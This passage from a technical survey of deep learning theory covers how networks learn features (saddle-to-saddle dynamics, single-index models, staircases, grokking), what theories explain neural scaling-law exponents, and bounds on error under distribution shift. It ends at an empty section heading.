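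Nikhil Vyas and colleagues tested the conjecture in 2023 by training networks of different widths with feature-learning scaling. On an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same loss throughout training and made nearly the same predictions on individual test images. On ImageNet and in language modelling, the networks agreed early in training but diverged later. Some of the difference was random and disappeared when the team averaged several networks. But an average of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so narrowness also caused a systematic error.

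A systematic error is compatible with the hypothesis if it shrinks as networks widen. The hypothesis would fail for a task if each doubling of the width, with the same data and properly scaled learning rates, kept changing the predictions by as much as the previous one. It would also fail if networks generalised only when their width was limited, for instance because a narrow network has to learn a rule where a wider one would memorise the training data.

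Even convergence on a fixed dataset might not be enough for language models. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so training on 20 tokens per weight requires roughly four times as much data. With a fixed dataset, the amount of data per weight instead falls to zero as width goes to infinity. If limited capacity shapes what language models learn, the relevant limit is one in which width and data grow together.

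## How do networks learn features, and why sometimes suddenly?

The simplest network that learns features has two layers and no activation functions. It can compute only linear functions of its input, but its output depends on products of weights, which makes training nonlinear. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how such a network learns over time.

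### One mode at a time

They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs then split into separate modes. Each mode links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. Let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to the output pattern. Under gradient flow, in suitable units of time,

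da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so two tiny weights both grow slowly. If they start equal, the learned strength u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is exponential at first and stops when u reaches s. For two modes, of strength 3 and 1, the equation gives these times:

| Starting value of u | Strength s | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
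|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 2.12 | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 |

With the larger starting value, the loss curve has a short plateau between times 1.70 and 2.35. With the smaller one, the plateau lasts almost 3 units of time, but each rise takes exactly as long as with the larger value. Small initial weights therefore make learning look more sudden by lengthening the plateau.

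The stages in learning come from having two layers of weights. A single layer can represent the same functions, but its equation is du/dt = s − u, so starting from zero it has learned half of every mode by time 0.69, whatever the mode's strength.

On a plateau, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall in some direction. For example, if the network multiplies two weights a and b and both are zero, both of their gradients are zero too, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Theorists call the progress from one plateau to the next "saddle-to-saddle dynamics".

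The same growth produces the preference for low rank seen earlier in matrix factorisation. At time 2 in the first example, the network has learned 98% of the strong mode and 5% of the weak one, so the function it computes is nearly rank 1. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network learns only the strongest ones. Saxe and colleagues note that every other resting point is an unstable saddle.

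They also trained a network with tanh activations on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree of categories. They found similar learning curves but warned that the similarity probably depends on the task. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports proofs of saddle-to-saddle dynamics for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data. Nobody has proved that deeper nonlinear networks follow these dynamics for the whole of training. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) covers the first escape from a saddle and finds a bias towards low rank there.

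### Finding a hidden direction

A linear network cannot show how training finds the inputs that matter to a nonlinear function. Theorists study this with a single-index model, in which the label depends on one hidden direction v in a space of d dimensions:

y = g(v·x)

The inputs x are Gaussian. Suppose the learner knows g and has to find v by adjusting a unit vector w. Let m = w·v be the overlap, which is 1 when w = v. If w starts at random and the dimension d is large, m is only about 1/√d in size.

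To see how hard the search is, we can write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another for Gaussian inputs. The first few are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and z⁴ − 6z² + 3. If βₖ is the coefficient of the kth polynomial, scaled to have variance 1, the expected squared loss is

constant − 2 Σₖ βₖ² mᵏ

When m is small, the lowest power dominates. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call that power the information exponent. They prove how many examples SGD needs if it uses each example once. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the requirements for 1,000 dimensions are:

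| Function g(z) | Information exponent | Examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(z) or z³ | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| z² | 2 | d log d | 7,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 million |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 1 billion |

Subtracting 3z from z³ makes the task about a thousand times harder, because it removes the part of the function that correlates with z.

A rough calculation gives the power d^(k−1) for exponents k of 3 or more. Suppose the learning rate is δ/d. Each example then raises m by about (δ/d)·m^(k−1) on average, so from a start of 1/√d the search takes about d^(k/2)/δ examples. Each example also adds a random error of about δ/d, and after T examples these errors add up to about √T·δ/d. This total must stay below 1/√d or it will outweigh the signal, so T can be at most about d/δ². The search can finish within that limit only if δ is at most about d^(1−k/2), so at best it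 takes about d^(k−1) examples.

Once m is well above zero, the rest of training takes about d examples. For z³ − 3z in 1,000 dimensions, SGD uses about a million examples to find a rough direction and about a thousand to refine it. The loss therefore stays nearly flat for almost the whole run and then drops quickly.

### Staircases

When the label depends on several hidden variables, learning one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four ±1 variables hidden among d inputs. The first is z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, which they call a staircase. The second is z₁z₂z₃z₄, the parity of four bits.

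In the staircase, z₁ correlates with the label and is easy to find. Once the network has learned z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ equally easy to find, and so on. With the product alone, no single variable correlates with the label, so the network has to find all four at once. The staircase label includes intermediate steps, and labelling such steps also made parity easier to learn in the earlier example.

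Abbe and colleagues turn this into a measure called leap complexity. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the product. They conjecture that a standard network trained on fresh examples needs about d^(L−1) steps for a leap L of at least 2, and about d steps for a leap of 1.

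Kernel methods, including networks in the NTK limit, don't learn features, so they gain nothing from the staircase. They need on the order of d⁴ examples or features for either function, because both have degree 4. With 100 inputs, that is 100 million. Again ignoring constants, SGD with one example per step would take about 100 steps for the staircase and a million for the product.

The proof covers less than the conjecture. It applies only to two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, trained one layer at a time with modified gradient steps, and it shows step-by-step learning only when the leaps grow as training proceeds. In an experiment, Abbe and colleagues used ordinary SGD to train a network of 300 units on a function that depends on 14 of 100 input variables. The network learned the function's four terms in order and took longer to make larger leaps. The definition of leap assumes independent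 inputs, so we cannot directly compute the leap of a task involving photographs or text.

### Using the same data twice

The information exponent reflects both the function being learned and a particular way of training, in which each step uses fresh data. With squared loss, the gradient then depends on the label y only through averages of y times some function of the input, as in the parity example. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restriction disappears if the network sees the same batch twice.

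The first step adds every training input, scaled in proportion to its label, to each unit's weights. When one of those inputs is used again, the unit's response to it contains a term that depends on its label. The second gradient then involves nonlinear functions of the label, such as its cube.

The cube is enough for y = z³ − 3z. This label has the opposite sign to z between −√3 and √3 and the same sign outside that range. The contributions from inside and outside the range cancel, so y is uncorrelated with z. Cubing y gives more weight to the large labels outside the range, so the contributions no longer cancel and the average of y³z is 324. In simulations with 5,000 dimensions and 15,000 examples, two steps on the same batch found part of the hidden direction, while two steps on separate batches learned nothing.

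This result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could reduce the number of examples only to about d^(L/2). Dandi and colleagues found that many functions need only about d examples, however large their leap. Functions that are even in z, such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3, remain difficult. Reversing the sign of z leaves the label unchanged, so no transformation of the label correlates with z. As a result, training on a batch of about d examples makes no progress in any fixed number of steps as d grows.

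*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) studies what an algorithm could achieve if it could transform the labels. It defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any such transformation can produce. If the generative exponent is q, an efficient statistical-query algorithm needs about d^(q/2) examples, or about d if q is 1 or 2. An exhaustive search would need only about d examples in every case, but would take far too long. The paper also constructs smooth functions with arbitrarily large generative exponents, so some functions remain hard even with data reuse. The algorithm it gives to reach the d^(q/2) limit is a special-purpose estimator, so it does not show that ordinary network training reaches that limit.

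*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that very noisy labels can make even functions with a favourable exponent much harder to learn efficiently.

### Solvable networks with quadratic units

In 2025, several groups solved a network that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs. Each hidden unit squares its input, so the output is

f(x) = Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)² = xᵀSx, where S = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ

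Suppose the true function is xᵀTx, the inputs are Gaussian and we subtract the average from each output. Gradient flow on unlimited data then gives, in suitable units,

dS/dt = TS + ST − 2S²

If S and T have the same eigenvectors, each eigenvalue u of S obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u), where s is the matching eigenvalue of T. This is exactly the equation for a linear network, so the network again learns strong directions before weak ones. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues analysed this kind of equation in 2025 for targets with many hidden directions of different strengths.

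By the same formula, the sum of the squared weights is the trace of S, which equals its nuclear norm because S has no negative eigenvalues. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours functions that use few directions. Vittorio Erba and colleagues used this in 2025 to calculate the training and test errors of such networks in high dimensions. The nuclear norm describes the effect of weight decay exactly here because the penalty is explicit, although it failed as a general description of gradient descent's implicit bias in matrix factorisation.

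Such a network can compute only quadratic functions, however many units it has. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe two-layer training more generally as two alternating phases. During a plateau, inactive units slowly turn towards useful directions. Then one becomes active and grows quickly, and the loss drops. They applied this to quadratic networks learning modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The networks learned the waves that make up the data one at a time, from largest to smallest.

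### Grokking

With fresh data, training and test loss drop together, but in grokking a network fits its training set long before it generalises. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022, after training small transformers to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97, with each number represented as an arbitrary symbol. A network trained on half of the division table answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. The rise looks sudden partly because the graph has a logarithmic time axis, and on a linear axis it would fill most of the run.

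In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. To add a and b, it represented each number as an angle on a circle, combined the angles and gave each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score is 1 when c is the right answer. For any one frequency k, some wrong answers score 0.998. Different wrong answers come close at different frequencies, so the network added up the scores for five frequencies.

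Nanda and colleagues then measured the two kinds of learning separately. They removed the five frequencies to see how much the network relied on memorising, and removed everything else to see how well the addition method worked alone. The network memorised its training set in about 1,400 passes through the data. The addition method then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, while test loss stayed high. Test loss fell only in the next few thousand passes, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

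So a gradual change inside the network produced a late jump in its test performance. Nanda and colleagues could not have used these measurements to predict the jump, though, because they identified the five frequencies from the finished network. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some networks learn modular addition with a different algorithm.

### Why does generalisation come late?

One explanation for grokking is the size of the weights. In 2022 Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark argued that a network with large initial weights first fits its data without generalising, and that weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights to a size at which it generalises. They produced grokking on MNIST digits by enlarging the initial weights and using a small training set.

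Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that circuit efficiency determines whether a network memorises its examples or learns a general rule. A circuit is a part of the network that produces answers in a particular way, and an efficient circuit produces confident answers with small weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical amount of data, the rule is therefore more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

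This theory predicted, surprisingly, that a network that has already learned the rule should go back to memorising if training continues on less than the critical amount of data. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. It is strong evidence for their account, because slowness in finding the rule would not explain why a network later loses it.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) instead attribute grokking to a change from lazy to rich training. The network first fits its training data with its initial features, which suit the task badly, and learns better features later. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a polynomial regression task without weight decay, a test that separates their explanation from the other two. The network still grokked, so grokking does not require weight decay. Scaling the network's output, which controls how lazy training is, changed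 the delay.

But networks trained on modular arithmetic often fail to grok without weight decay. In 2025, Lucas Prieto and colleagues traced much of this failure to rounding. When the right answer's score exceeds the others by about 20, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient becomes zero and training stops. With a modified loss that avoids this problem, their networks grokked without weight decay.

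Neil Mallinar and colleagues provided further evidence for the feature-learning explanation in 2024. They found that a kernel method that repeatedly updates its features also groks modular arithmetic, although it fits the training data exactly from the first round and does not use gradient descent. In both neural networks and this method, grokking seems to happen because the model learns useful features after it has fitted its data. This does not explain ungrokking, where the features are already good, so we still need circuit efficiency, or something like it, to explain why weight decay favours one solution over another.

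### Does it happen in large models?

Nobody seems to have clearly demonstrated grokking, in its original sense, in the main training run of a large language model. Such a run rarely repeats text, so the model seldom fits its data long before it generalises. In 2025 Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou reported a local form of grokking in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. The loss on some groups of training examples levelled off before the model improved on related benchmark tasks. This is weaker evidence than Power and colleagues had, because a benchmark may test different skills from the training text, and a delay could mean only that those skills take longer to learn.

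Large models learn some abilities abruptly. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models quickly became better at using earlier text at about the time they formed induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The models were training on fresh data, so this was not grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which many heads developed this behaviour gradually and their combined effect produced the sharp change. A jump in performance is therefore poor evidence that any single part of the network changed suddenly.

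### What is a feature?

None of the solvable models in this section is both deep and nonlinear. Deep linear networks can have many layers but compute only linear functions, while the nonlinear models have only two layers and use simple artificial data. Simon and colleagues list a solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning as an open problem. Without one, we cannot calculate how the features in one layer affect what the next layer learns, and this effect is presumably a large part of what depth contributes.

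Researchers also do not agree on what a feature is. In the models above, it may be a mode, a hidden direction or a wave of a given frequency. Those who study the insides of trained networks often mean a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as a language or a person.

According to Simon and colleagues, theorists agree that training must at least change the hidden activations for a given input to count as feature learning. This is too weak to be a definition. Rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU unit can change its activation without changing the network's function, so a network can meet the requirement without learning anything. A stricter definition might ignore changes of scale, but in a linear network we can also rotate the hidden layer and undo the rotation in the next one. Individual hidden units then have no fixed meaning, although the modes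 stay the same. We can recognise the right features for modular addition because we know the mathematics of the task. Nobody has an equivalent description of what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so we cannot yet state precisely which features a network should learn from photographs, let alone prove that it learns them.

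## Can theory predict the gains from scale?

Predicting a network's average loss may not require knowing which features it learns. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured how test error falls as training sets grow in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field it roughly followed a power law, meaning that multiplying the data by a given factor always divided the error by the same factor. Better architectures lowered the error but hardly changed how fast it fell. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar laws for language models as they varied model size, data and compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind summarised their own experiments in 2022, including those behind their Chinchilla model, with the formula

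L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

for N weights and D training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the other two terms make up the reducible loss. Researchers chose this formula because it fitted their measurements, without deriving it from a theory of learning.

The exponents determine how expensive progress is. To halve the term A/N^α, we have to multiply N by 2^(1/α):

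| Exponent | Increase needed to halve the term |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.141 | about 140 times |
| 0.185 | about 42 times |
| 1/3 | 8 times |
| 1/2 | 4 times |
| 1 | 2 times |

Scaling exponents are hard to measure. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted Hoffmann's data and obtained E = 1.82, A = 478 and α = 0.35. With unlimited data, models with 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ weights would then have losses of 2.61, 2.18 and 1.98. If we wrongly assumed that E was zero, we would calculate an exponent of 0.08 from the first two losses and 0.04 from the last two. Kaplan's formulas left out the constant E, which is probably part of why their exponents were below 0.1. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, the data exponent mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, so a theory doesn't have one exact number to match.

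Estimates of the best model size for a given amount of compute depend even on which weights are counted in the model size, N. Kaplan's results implied that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and Hoffmann's that it grows roughly as the square root. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be about 29 times larger by Kaplan's estimate and about 10 times larger by Hoffmann's. Using two-layer transformers, Barkeshli and colleagues came close to Kaplan's result when they left out the weights that represent individual tokens, and close to Hoffmann's when they included them.

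### Adding up what is left to learn

The simplest explanation for a power law divides a task into components. Suppose component i adds an error of i^−(1+b) until the network learns it, and a network of size N learns the first N components. The remaining error is

Σ_{i>N} i^−(1+b) ≈ ∫_N^∞ x^−(1+b) dx = N^−b / b

If b is 0.5, learning 100 components leaves an error of about 0.2, and learning 10,000 leaves about 0.02. The task alone determines the exponent b. If the components' errors fell exponentially instead, the remaining error would also fall exponentially rather than as a power law.

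In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that the components are discrete skills and facts, and that how often texts require each one follows a power law. Their theory also predicts the effect of data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, D training examples are enough to learn the skills with a frequency above about 1/D. These are roughly the first D^(1/(1+b)) skills, so the loss falls as D^(−b/(1+b)). The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the size exponent. With a size exponent of 0.35, it should be 0.26, but the refit of Hoffmann's data gives 0.37.

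Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial collection of parity tasks with power-law frequencies. Networks learned individual tasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. For real text, they grouped tokens that had similar gradients in a language model, and the sizes of the groups roughly followed a power law. This is weaker evidence, because the groups depend on the clustering method. They also estimated the exponent for the Pythia models without including the irreducible loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that including it changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

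Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. Realistic images may lie near a surface whose dimension, d, is far smaller than the number of pixels. A network with N weights can divide this surface into about N regions, each of width N^(−1/d). If the network is linear in each region, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss is proportional to the square of that error, and so to N^(−4/d).

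Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this relationship on artificial tasks where they could vary d, and tested it on image classifiers and language models. For language, the implied dimension depends heavily on how we fit the curve. An exponent of 0.076, Kaplan's estimate for model size, implies about 53 dimensions, while 0.35 implies about 11. Barkeshli and colleagues also object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious surface of this kind.

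Yasaman Bahri and colleagues (2021) showed that the exponent depends on the data only in some cases. If the dataset is fixed and the network is widened, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as 1/width, because random differences between finite networks average out. Their experiments on several architectures and datasets gave exponents close to 1, as this predicts. The exponent depends on the data when network size or the amount of data limits how finely the network can represent the function. For a fixed kernel with power-law eigenvalues, the renormalisation account of regression gives the exponent's value.

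### Overlapping features

The sum over unlearned components assumes that a network does not represent a component at all until it has room for it. A language model might instead represent all of them imprecisely. It typically has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens but represents each as a vector of at most a few thousand numbers, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Researchers call this sharing of dimensions superposition.

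Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small network that compresses many features into m numbers and then reconstructs them. They used weight decay to control how many features the network represented. When it represented only the most frequent ones, the loss was close to the sum over the missing features. If feature i had frequency i^−a, with a above 1, the exponent was about a − 1, as the simple derivation predicts.

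When the network represented all the features, the loss came from interference between them. When many directions are well spread out in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. The loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line, but it fell faster for a steep power law with an exponent a above about 1.5.

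Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The squared overlaps between token directions in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla models. These results are good evidence that language models use superposition, but weaker evidence that superposition sets the exponent, because the wider models in these families also tend to be deeper.

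Even with overlap, the exponent can depend on the data. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) analyse a model that predicts each token from the previous one, using fixed random directions, in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. In their formula, the loss depends on both width and how steeply token frequencies fall, and they report a close match on two collections of real text.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, make a stronger claim, that current language models share the same exponents whatever the details of their data. They propose

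loss = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E

where τ is training time, measured by adding up the learning rates, and ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute the 1/3 to softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, because gradients shrink as its predictions become confident. They attribute the term in ℓ to layers that independently reduce similar errors. The number of weights is about 12m²ℓ, so if width and depth grow together, the loss falls as N^(−1/3). In a single pass through the data, D grows with τ, which gives D^(−1/3). Dividing compute optimally between the two gives an exponent of 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute.

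On four Pythia models, the fitted time exponent was between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the prediction. The evidence for width and depth is weaker because Liu and Gore fixed those exponents in advance and fitted only the coefficients. They also count two published estimates of Chinchilla's data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, as close to 1/3. But halving the data term takes 12 times as much data if the exponent is 0.28 and 6.5 times as much if it is 0.37, so the agreement is too loose for planning an expensive training run.

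### Predicting an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from two properties of the text. The argument has four steps:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β.
2. A sample of P tokens measures correlations with an error of about 1/√P. A learner can therefore detect them only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)), called the prediction horizon.
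3. The next token becomes easier to predict as we see more of the preceding text. With n previous tokens, the remaining uncertainty is above its minimum by an amount proportional to n^−γ.
4. If the network quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, we can substitute the horizon for n. The reducible loss is then proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

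| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, from token correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ, from uncertainty about the next token | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text and fitted exponents to the first few points of the resulting loss curve, then to progressively more. On WikiText, the fitted exponent agreed with the prediction, given the 95% confidence intervals, even when they used all eight points. On TinyStories, it agreed as long as they used no more than ten of the twelve points. In a more demanding test, they used β and γ to rescale the separate loss curves for each number of previous tokens, and the curves nearly coincided, as the theory predicted.

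This is the closest anyone has come to predicting an exponent for real text, but the prediction still requires some trained models. β comes from counting pairs of tokens. Long contexts are too varied to count, so γ is measured using models already trained on the largest dataset. In effect, the theory uses how loss changes with context length to predict how it changes with the amount of data. Several architectures gave similar values of γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text. A stricter test would be to publish the exponent for a new collection of text before training models on different amounts of it.

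The experiments also cover only horizons of a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, correlations decay differently beyond about 32 tokens, so the same exponent may not hold for larger datasets. The theory could fail for shallow networks too, because they may not learn quickly enough to use everything within the horizon.

The predicted exponents are well below Liu and Gore's 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the language statistics describe early training, and that their law applies once the model's predictions become confident. Part of the difference may come from curve fitting, since Cagnetta and colleagues treat the irreducible loss as negligible when they rescale their curves. Fitting both sets of experiments with the same formula would help separate these explanations.

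The two theories also differ on whether repeating data can help. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, a fixed text limits the horizon no matter how long we train. Liu and Gore argue that once a dataset is large and varied enough, it is no longer the main limit, and that further passes through it could keep lowering the loss. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists training with several passes as an area that urgently needs theory.

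### Power laws without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues measured how the exponents change as the data become simpler, rather than trying to predict them. Their simplest data were random walks on a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points, where each step moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. Although neither the connections nor the walks contain a power law, when two-layer transformers learned to predict the next step, the loss followed a power law in both model size and amount of data. Power laws fitted the loss curves much better than exponentials did.

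They also generated text from simple language models of increasing complexity, and trained new transformers on it with the same settings:

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from pairs of adjacent tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
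| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These results show that loss can follow a power law even when the data does not, at least for small transformers. Power laws in language could still set the exponents for language models. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that power laws might also develop inside the network during training.

We do not have a theory for even the simplest row, the random walk. A learner that estimated the walk by counting transitions would have a reducible loss proportional to 1/D, which is a data exponent of 1, but the transformers' exponent was only 0.75.

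The training method also affects the size exponent. The results in the table use µP, the scaling rules that let learning rates transfer between model sizes. With standard scaling, a longer context and larger batches, the size exponent for web text was 0.35 instead of 0.50. Because several settings changed at once, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from µP.

### Describing the data

The same architecture and settings gave quite different scaling exponents for random walks and web text, so no theory of the architecture alone could predict both. *High-Dimensional Statistics* observes that exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, and that current theory only partly explains this. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that the exponent can also depend on how engineers preprocess the data and on whether the network learns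 features, so measuring the data once is not enough to predict it.

One approach is to build artificial data whose known structure resembles that of language or images. In the random hierarchy model, which some of Cagnetta's team helped to introduce, a class label expands into high-level parts, and each part expands into smaller ones, down to the visible input. For an image, the levels might be an animal, its head and the edges of an ear. Each part has several interchangeable versions, like synonyms.

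Suppose there are eight classes and three levels, each part splits in two, and each has four versions. This gives 131,072 possible inputs, but the theory predicts that a deep network needs only about 8 × 4³ = 512 examples, ignoring constants. Interchangeable versions have the same correlation with the label, so the network can learn to group them, and then repeat this at the next level. The number of examples a deep network needs grows as a power of the input length, whereas a shallow network needs exponentially many.

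A hierarchy can also produce the power laws that Cagnetta and colleagues measured. When the distance between two tokens doubles, their common origin is typically one level higher. If each level weakens the correlation by the same factor, the correlation falls as a power of distance. For TinyStories, β is 0.88, which means that each doubling of distance multiplies the correlation by 0.54.

In 2025, Alessandro Favero and colleagues tested a related prediction on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Models trained on more data produced text and images that were coherent over longer distances. This supports the hierarchical picture but doesn't identify the hierarchy in real photographs. Architecture also matters, because on some artificial hierarchies convolutional networks need less data than Cagnetta and colleagues' formula suggests. These networks apply the same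 filter at every position, so they can reuse what they learn.

A second approach measures how much structure a learner could extract from data, without specifying what the structure is. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) considers the shortest total description of the data that a learner with limited computing power could use. This description consists of a model and the details the model fails to predict, and epiplexity is the length of the model. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has almost no epiplexity, because such a learner cannot distinguish it from random noise, even though the generator may be a short program.

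This definition helps explain a puzzle that *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes. In classical information theory, a deterministic calculation cannot add information, yet models can learn from synthetic data and from playing against themselves. The calculation can reveal structure that a learner with limited computing power could not have worked out alone. Epiplexity also counts the resources needed to obtain the model, which compression bounds leave out.

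We can estimate epiplexity from the area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss. If the reducible loss falls as D^(−1/3), where D is the amount of data, this area grows as D^(2/3), so a model extracts four times as much structure from eight times the data. But this calculation assumes the scaling law, so it cannot explain the exponent. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict exponents in advance across realistic settings.

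### Average loss and particular abilities

We could forecast the loss perfectly and still not know what a model can do. Suppose a skill affects one token in 100,000, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens by 5 bits. The average loss falls by only 0.00005 bits. According to the refitted formula, a model with a billion weights would gain as much from having 0.03% more weights. Michaud and colleagues argue that the average loss falls smoothly because a network learns many such skills at different times. If so, we cannot tell from the average loss which skills the network has learned.

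The way we score an ability can also make its progress look sudden. If an answer has 50 tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, the whole answer is right 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it is right 61% of the time. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability come from scores like this. We may be able to forecast such abilities by measuring the probability of each correct token in smaller models.

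Two models with the same loss may also have different abilities. Liu and colleagues speculate that models with different amounts of superposition could differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to later training, but they did not test this. Forecasting a particular ability therefore requires measuring it, and small models may show too little of it to reveal a trend.

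## Does theory cover inputs unlike the training data?

Standard generalisation bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. In practice the source often changes, which theorists call a distribution shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter trained on someone's work email and then used on their private email. The filter may classify private messages as spam because they differ from the work messages it was trained on, so a low error rate on work email doesn't guarantee a low error rate on private email.

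### A bound for a new source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error on a new source, called the target. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every classifier h in a collection satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

D is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the collection, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier achieves.

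The proof compares h with that best single classifier, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

We can estimate D from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, but estimating λ requires labels from the target. Suppose the target has the same inputs as the source but every label is reversed. Then D is zero, but a classifier with source error e has target error 1 − e, so λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. If the labels were unchanged, λ could be close to zero, yet the unlabelled inputs would be identical. Most of the bounds that Redko and colleagues list contain a term like λ.

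D is also a problem if the collection contains large networks. A network that can fit random labels can separate any two samples of inputs, even if both come from the same source. The estimate of D is then 1, its maximum, which makes the bound vacuous whatever λ is.

Some engineers try to reduce D by training a network to represent inputs from both sources in the same way, but this can increase λ. If 10% of work email is spam and 50% of private email is, a classifier that uses perfectly matched representations marks the same share of email as spam in both mailboxes, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 percentage points. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound on the joint error for methods of this type.

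### Equal test scores, different behaviour

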